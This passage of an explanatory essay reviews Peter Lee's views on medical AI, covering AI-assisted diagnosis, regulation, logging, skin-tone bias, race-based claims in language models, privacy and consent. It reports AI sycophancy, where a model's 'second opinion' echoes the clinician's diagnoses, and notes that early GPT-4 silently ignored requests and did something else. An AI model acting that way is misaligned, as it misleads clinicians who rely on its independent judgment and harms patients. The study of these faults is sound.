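On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% better. This result goes against Lee's order of work. But when the AI goes first, the clinician may follow it on a case where it is wrong, and the scores may not reflect that risk. Even with AI second, scores on these decisions fell in 12 cases after the clinician saw the AI's answer, though they rose in 52.

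Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion might not be independent. They had told the model to analyze each case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but the prompt contained both the case and the answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% when the AI went first. Sara Murray, the UC San Francisco executive, described consulting ChatGPT on her rounds by telling it how she was thinking about a case and asking what else there might be. Asking this way is natural with a colleague but may weaken the second opinion. A doctor could follow Lee's advice more safely by writing down a diagnosis, giving the AI only the facts of the case, and then comparing the two.

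Neither group in the trial did better than the AI alone. A reviewer can still help with unusual cases or facts missing from the prompt, but written cases are a poor test of that.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

The AI's tendency to repeat the clinician's diagnoses resembles sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user when it should not. Lee said in 2025 that the book had missed this problem. He described the early GPT-4 as "anti-sycophantic" and liable to call its user an idiot. Kohane had a "knockdown, drag-out fight" with it over biology and trusted it more as a result.

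Lee suspected that sycophancy was related to training models to follow instructions. Early GPT-4 would silently ignore a request and do something else, which made it useless for long tasks that had to be carried out faithfully. A model trained to be more obedient may also become more agreeable. Everett and colleagues point to a related cause, which is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

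When Goldberg asked whether developers could turn down sycophancy, Lee doubted that it would ever disappear completely. He said that medicine is inexact, and that even a superintelligent system would face guesses and value judgments where it could agree with the user too much. This argument conflates sycophancy with reasonable disagreement. Reasonable advisers will always disagree about some cases, but if a model changes its answer because it has seen the doctor's, researchers can measure that fault and developers can reduce it. Lee is probably right that some sycophancy will remain, but his argument does not show that enough must remain to matter.

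In 2025, Lee said that reasoning models hallucinated more than simpler ones. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made about 80% fewer factual errors than its earlier reasoning model, o3. The figure is OpenAI's own, but it makes Lee's comparison a poor guide to later models. His more general point that hallucination was still a real issue holds, as the 2026 study of errors in AI-written notes shows. Lee also admitted that he had once expected retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, to solve the problem, but it "turned out to be a lot harder".

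### Should AI need a license?

Lee and his coauthors had no proposal for regulating any of this, so their book included a conversation with GPT-4 about regulation. "We totally punted to the AI," Goldberg said later. In *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health*, a 2025 podcast episode by Lee, Ravitsky and colleagues, Lee told Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine that he did not know that any of the three coauthors was satisfied with the chapter.

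Adams brought up an idea from David Blumenthal, a physician and former federal health-technology official, and Bakul Patel, who had worked on digital health at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They suggested regulating generative AI somewhat as states regulate doctors. A system would have to complete a certain amount of training, pass tests, keep up with the medical literature and report its performance. It might also bear some kind of responsibility for its mistakes.

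Lee had considered and rejected a similar idea while writing the book, and he remained skeptical. He argued that a medical license assumes, without testing, that the candidate is human, cares about life, has some common sense and knows how to study. A model could pass every exam without meeting any of these assumptions.

Kohane asked in reply what the alternative was. Doctors who often perform a risky procedure get better results than those who rarely do, yet regulators set no minimum and patients seldom hear about it. Doctors also learn on the job, under supervision. He said an AI could do the same and work autonomously only once it had "done a thousand of them". He conceded, however, that medicine had no good environment for such a test. In the final episode, he predicted that health systems would put AIs into clinics much as they do new doctors in training.

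Lee's objection is strong against licensing by examination and weaker against Kohane's version, since supervised work can expose a lack of common sense. The larger problem is that models keep changing, as Lee's own NEJM article warned. A thousand supervised cases provide evidence about the version that handled them, but the developer may replace that version the following month. Revoking a model's license also wouldn't punish it as it would a doctor, so any penalty would have to fall on the company that made the model or the hospital that used it.

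Lee also told Adams that existing rules are mostly written for devices used by trained professionals. A consumer with a chatbot has no such training, and the range of possible harm seemed wider to Lee. His idea of a "second set of eyes" does not help here either, because patients usually have no medical work of their own to check.

### Codes, logs and the law

Adams led the academy's AI Code of Conduct, which her team based on a review of about 60 existing sets of principles. The academy published the final version in May 2025. Its six commitments are to advance humanity, ensure equity, engage the people affected, improve the well-being of the workforce, monitor performance, and innovate and learn. Adams wanted organizations to check their own rules against it, not adopt it wholesale. Monitoring is the most relevant commitment, since her team had found that earlier guidelines barely covered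 checking AI after installation. But the Code is voluntary, and it can't be used to decide who is at fault when a patient is harmed.

Kohane's proposal, MedLog, would at least help establish what happened. He most feared a systematic failure that nobody noticed, such as an AI that set a drug's dose 20% too high and raised the drug's complication rate from 1% to 5%. He wanted a record of the exact version of the AI, the data it had and the context of each decision. Lee compared MedLog to an aircraft's black box.

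*A global log for medical AI* (2025) turned the idea into a protocol whose records have nine fields, including the model, the user, the inputs, the outputs and the outcome. Its developers tried it on four systems in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. The logs showed that a tool for predicting whether patients would keep their appointments got worse during severe weather. The protocol can save space by recording only a sample of events, chosen by risk. A sample can show a trend but may omit the decision that a family wants explained. A hospital's log also wouldn't capture a doctor consulting ChatGPT on a personal phone, which Kohane said was happening all the time.

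Kohane, not Lee, warned in the 2025 discussion that premature regulation might focus on the wrong thing, and he urged health systems to propose rules themselves. Goldberg wanted somebody to regulate AI in medicine. Her claim that the United States had no standing regulation of it is too strong, because the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools by January 2026 and regulators were signaling changes in how they oversee some decision-support software, according to BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* (2026). But a general chatbot that a doctor consults informally fits poorly into a system built around devices with a stated purpose. Handler (2025) describes a report in which more than 60 experts, convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, called for stronger oversight because many tools remain untested.

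US law also relies on human oversight. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from FDA device rules if it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law does not require proof that they do so, or do it well. No federal statute settles who is liable when a clinician follows bad advice from a model, so ordinary malpractice and product-liability law largely decides. The clinician who made the decision is the obvious person to sue. A clinician who had followed Lee's 2023 advice could point to an independent judgment if it was recorded before the AI gave its answer.

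## What has Lee said about unequal care and patients' privacy?

Lee's hopes for fairer care start with access. He opened his 2025 podcast episode on ethics, made with colleagues, with a passage from his book that calls for "maximal safety and also maximum access". He and his coauthors accepted that AI in medicine needs guardrails but did not want them to keep people from benefiting. They called this balance tricky and did not say how to strike it. A safety rule that delays a useful tool does the most harm to people who have no other care, but those people also have no doctor to catch the tool's mistakes.

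In his 2023 interview with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Lee said he had used GPT-4 to decode notices from his health insurer and to explain the blood test results from his annual physical. During his father's long illness, he and his two sisters squabbled over how to use a 15-minute call with a specialist. They gave GPT-4 their father's test results, notes and medications and asked what to discuss. Lee said this calmed them down and helped them feel more in control.

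Lee's family already had insurance, a regular doctor and specialists to call, so his examples are about getting more out of existing care. His larger dream was to put the world's best medical information "into everybody's hands equally". He told the interviewer he had realized this would not be easy and that technology "isn't a silver bullet".

### Who has gained access so far?

The shortage of doctors is a good reason to want Lee's dream to work. In Microsoft Research's *What AI’s impact on individuals means for the health workforce and industry*, he reads a passage from the book estimating that the United States could be short up to 48,000 primary care doctors within a dozen years. Kohane said in the 2025 discussion published by Microsoft Research that even medical residents at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor. He added that some Harvard professors were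 paying at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for a "concierge" doctor.

Goldberg thought AI was probably making inequality worse, because better-off and better-connected people were the ones using it for their health. Kohane had just said that people with a real health problem now used it routinely, for example to ask about a rash while waiting six months for an appointment. Neither gave figures. Both could be right, since someone without a doctor may consult AI often and still gain less than someone who can take its suggestions to a specialist.

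Laura Adams of the National Academy of Medicine told Lee that a health system needs good governance to use AI safely. She feared that rural hospitals and community health centers would fall further behind wealthy urban ones.

The book had also considered poor countries, where many people have a cellphone but no healthcare. In the final episode from Microsoft Research, Goldberg said she still saw little use of AI among the half of humanity without decent care. Lee replied that Bill Gates, Microsoft's cofounder, had expressed "genuine surprise" that more was not happening. Lee's account stretches what Gates said in his interview, published by Microsoft. Gates was "stunned" that AI was not yet sitting in on every doctor's appointment, a complaint about slow adoption in general.

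Gates described "lots of pilots" in Africa funded by his foundation. Some directly advised pregnant women or people with symptoms of infection, and others helped health workers. He hoped patients could eventually consult an AI with the breadth of a doctor and local knowledge, but said "We're not there yet". He expected poor countries to adopt AI more boldly than rich ones because the alternative there was often no doctor.

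That comparison justifies using an imperfect tool only if its advice is better than none, and false reassurance can keep a sick person from traveling to a clinic. Gates also said that models would need to learn African languages and dialects and the diseases common in each place. He considered this straightforward, but until developers do it, the people with the fewest alternatives will have a tool built mainly for people elsewhere.

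### Software that reads skin

In 2025 Lee told Roxana Daneshjou, a Stanford dermatologist, that he and his coauthors had noticed biases but "underestimated the magnitude of the issue". He said afterwards he doubted any of them had understood its full implications, and credited her research with making these clear.

One of the studies he praised, *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022), predates GPT-4 and concerns programs that classify photographs. The researchers collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. Biopsies had shown whether each lesion was cancer. The researchers matched patients with light skin to those with dark skin as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date, then tested three programs on the photographs.

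The scores below give the chance that a program rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random benign lesion. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Program | Score on earlier tests | Light skin | Dark skin | Light and dark skin after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not retrained |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 and 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 and 0.77 |

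DeepDerm did no better than guessing on dark skin. It flagged 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. Skin tone explains only part of the drop in performance, because all three programs also scored much lower on light skin than they had before, partly because the Stanford photographs included uncommon diseases.

Retraining on the new photographs closed the gap in the two programs that the researchers could modify. A training method designed for fairness had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap, which suggests that the lack of dark skin in its original training data was the main problem. The retrained programs were tested on photographs from the same clinics, so they might do less well elsewhere.

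Three dermatologists judged the same photographs and, by majority vote, identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. They could not examine the patients, so these figures do not measure how accurately they diagnose in ordinary practice. But developers often train software on dermatologists' opinions of photographs, and the software can learn their mistakes.

Later work supports the main finding. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from 2025, found an average gap between skin tones of 0.07 on the same kind of score, smaller than the gap in any of the three programs from 2022. It also found that performance was best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphones, which weakens the hope of reaching people who have a phone but no dermatologist.

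Reviewers have criticized both the evidence and the remedy. According to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, the Stanford collection is small, and the Fitzpatrick scale, which Daneshjou and colleagues used to sort patients, was never meant as a general measure of skin tone. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* argues that balancing skin tones alone will not remove bias, because the type of image and the mix of diseases also matter.

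### False ideas about race in language models

Language models can also repeat false ideas about race that doctors once learned as fact. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester, Daneshjou and colleagues (2023) put nine questions to GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, asking each one five times. Every model gave some answers that contained debunked claims.

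Answers about kidney function were among the worst. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than white patients with the same blood test result, which could make kidney disease look milder than it was. Some of GPT-4's answers recommended adjusting for race and gave a false claim about muscle mass as the reason. Another GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10–15% lower in Black people. When the question about lungs did not mention race, no model's answer mentioned it.

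The models did better on other subjects. All four rejected the idea that white people have larger brains, and every time it was asked, GPT-4 correctly denied that Black and white patients have different pain thresholds. But all four gave false information about skin thickness.

Answers changed from one attempt to the next, so a hospital that asked each question only once might have missed some of the errors. The physicians picked questions likely to expose known falsehoods, so their results do not measure how often such errors would occur in ordinary use. The models are also old, and Daneshjou told Lee in 2025 that her team had not fully checked newer ones.

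*Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of how language models explain childhood obesity, refers to growing evidence that leading commercial models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases. But its first example is the 2023 study by Omiye and colleagues, so that passage adds little about current models.

### Is bias easier to fix in software than in doctors?

When Lee suggested in the coauthors' discussion that their book had underplayed bias, Kohane disagreed. He said that 100,000 practicing doctors certainly have biases, perhaps all in the same direction, but that he could not measure them, and could not practically change them even if he knew what they were. With AI, he said, he could measure bias cheaply and on a large scale, and correct at least some of it. Goldberg agreed.

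Retraining the skin programs illustrates Kohane's point well, but measuring bias requires the right test. According to Daneshjou and colleagues, no public collection before theirs had included biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin, so outsiders could not easily have found the problem. Correcting bias requires access to the software, which the researchers did not have for ModelDerm. A hospital that rents a language model usually depends on the company that made it to correct any bias.

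A third study that Daneshjou described to Lee is harder for Kohane to answer. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI's help affected doctors' diagnoses. By Daneshjou's account, the researchers told the doctors that the AI was fair across skin tones. Its help made their diagnoses more accurate on both light and dark skin, but in some situations the accuracy gap between the two widened because doctors trusted the AI more often when the patient was white.

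The researchers had already dealt with bias in the software, but some returned when doctors used it. Patients with dark skin still received more accurate diagnoses than they would have without AI, so a hospital that measured only average accuracy would call this a success. Daneshjou wants hospitals to evaluate the doctor and the AI together, and to look for a smaller gap between skin tones as well as better results.

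Lee was especially interested in using AI to detect bias. He told the Institute for Healthcare Improvement that GPT-4 has biases "just like human beings" but is "amazingly good" at spotting them in decisions by people or other AI systems. His example was a scenario about informed consent and biased decision-making, and he gave no success rate. The kidney answers suggest that a model may recognize prejudice in a story about a doctor and still recommend a biased formula, because the formula looks like standard medical practice.

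Daneshjou said an exchange with Lee on Twitter about this claim had inspired a research project. Her team had other language models look for bias in a model's answer and write critiques, which the first model used to improve its answer. Lee later described the work as showing that AI can spot biased decisions "by others", but Daneshjou described a system that checked answers written by AI. To find bias in how a hospital treats people, an AI would need records of what the hospital did for different groups of patients.

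Lee asked useful questions about bias during these conversations, but he did not say what evidence of equal performance companies, including Microsoft, should have to produce before selling a medical AI tool.

### What happens to patients' information?

Lee said less about privacy, which his NEJM article with colleagues covers in a few sentences. He and his coauthors noted that GPT-4 had not learned from private health records, and proposed that patients give informed consent before it listened to a visit. They had experimented with conversations recorded by Nuance's DAX, but used the public transcript about Meg, the college runner, "to respect patient privacy". They did not say what the patients in the Nuance recordings had agreed to.

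Keeping private records out of the training data does not protect what people type into a chatbot later. Lee's family gave GPT-4 a large part of his father's medical history, and he did not mention privacy when he told the story in the published interview. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a company whose chatbot a patient consults directly.

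In the coauthors' discussion, Goldberg said she wanted a service where patients could upload their whole medical record "without worrying about any privacy or other issues", and that as far as she knew none existed. Lee used her remark to move on to the next episode. The question matters to Lee's employer, Microsoft. In the final episode, Goldberg mentioned an interview in which a reporter said that the company's Copilot and Bing were receiving 50 million medical queries a day.

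Lee's vision for medicine would use a great many patient records. He wants a doctor to be able to ask an AI how the 500 patients most similar to the one in the room were diagnosed and treated, and how they fared. He said after the Gates interview that he no longer saw any barriers to this. In those remarks, he did not discuss whether those 500 people would have a say in the use of their records, which could be a barrier.

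### Should patients know about recordings and AI-written messages?

Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who heads The Hastings Center for Bioethics, brought up consent to recording on Lee's podcast. She supports ambient scribes, but she was surprised that many institutions did not think they had to tell patients about them. "People don't like being recorded without their consent," she said. Patients worry that a private conversation could end up in the wrong hands or with a company, and she feared a crisis of trust if they learned of the recording afterwards.

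Stanford's clinicians tell patients before they start the scribe, which shows that disclosure is possible. Lee had assumed informed consent in his NEJM article. But when Ravitsky told him that some hospitals were not even informing patients, he only murmured agreement and turned to her research on written messages. He did not say whether Microsoft should require its customers to tell patients.

That research, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,455 people. More than 75% of respondents were satisfied with the message, whoever had written it. They preferred AI-written messages to human-written ones by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. However, respondents were less satisfied when told that the author was AI than when told it was a human. Ravitsky added that people who were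 told nothing about the author were as satisfied as those who were told that a clinician had written the message, probably because they assumed one had.

A hospital that cared only about patient satisfaction would therefore use AI without telling patients. Ravitsky rejected this because patients have a right to know and because secrecy could damage trust in the long run. She also thought disclosure might become unnecessary once most people expect AI to write their messages, which she said could happen within two years.

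Lee asked whether the kind of information in the message mattered. Ravitsky said the survey had found no difference between more and less serious subjects, but that researchers had not examined this closely. Lee then asked about a video call with a perfect replica of the doctor, designed to fool the patient. She thought that would be more misleading than an unlabeled message, because the patient would have good reason to believe the doctor was there.

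Many real messages are harder to label than the ones in the survey because a clinician has edited an AI draft. Since January 2025, California has required health providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, an approach that relies on providers reading carefully.

Ravitsky questioned her own position too. She noted that patients do not know whether their doctor is tired, up to date or good at a procedure, and that human error in medicine is common. She wondered whether it was "AI exceptionalism" to demand consent for every AI tool, and whether such a high standard might keep patients from benefiting. When Lee played this passage to his coauthors, Goldberg said, "Who cares about informed consent about AI," and that she neither wanted it nor thought it necessary. Kohane said AI should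 be compared with the medicine people have today.

Their argument works better for a program that checks a prescription than for one that records a visit. A recording creates a new copy of a private conversation, which someone could leak or sell, and the custom of asking permission to record people is much older than AI. Lee answered Goldberg with "Wow", then repeated a joke doctors had told him, that the person who graduates last in a medical school class is still called "doctor". He did not say whether he agreed with her.
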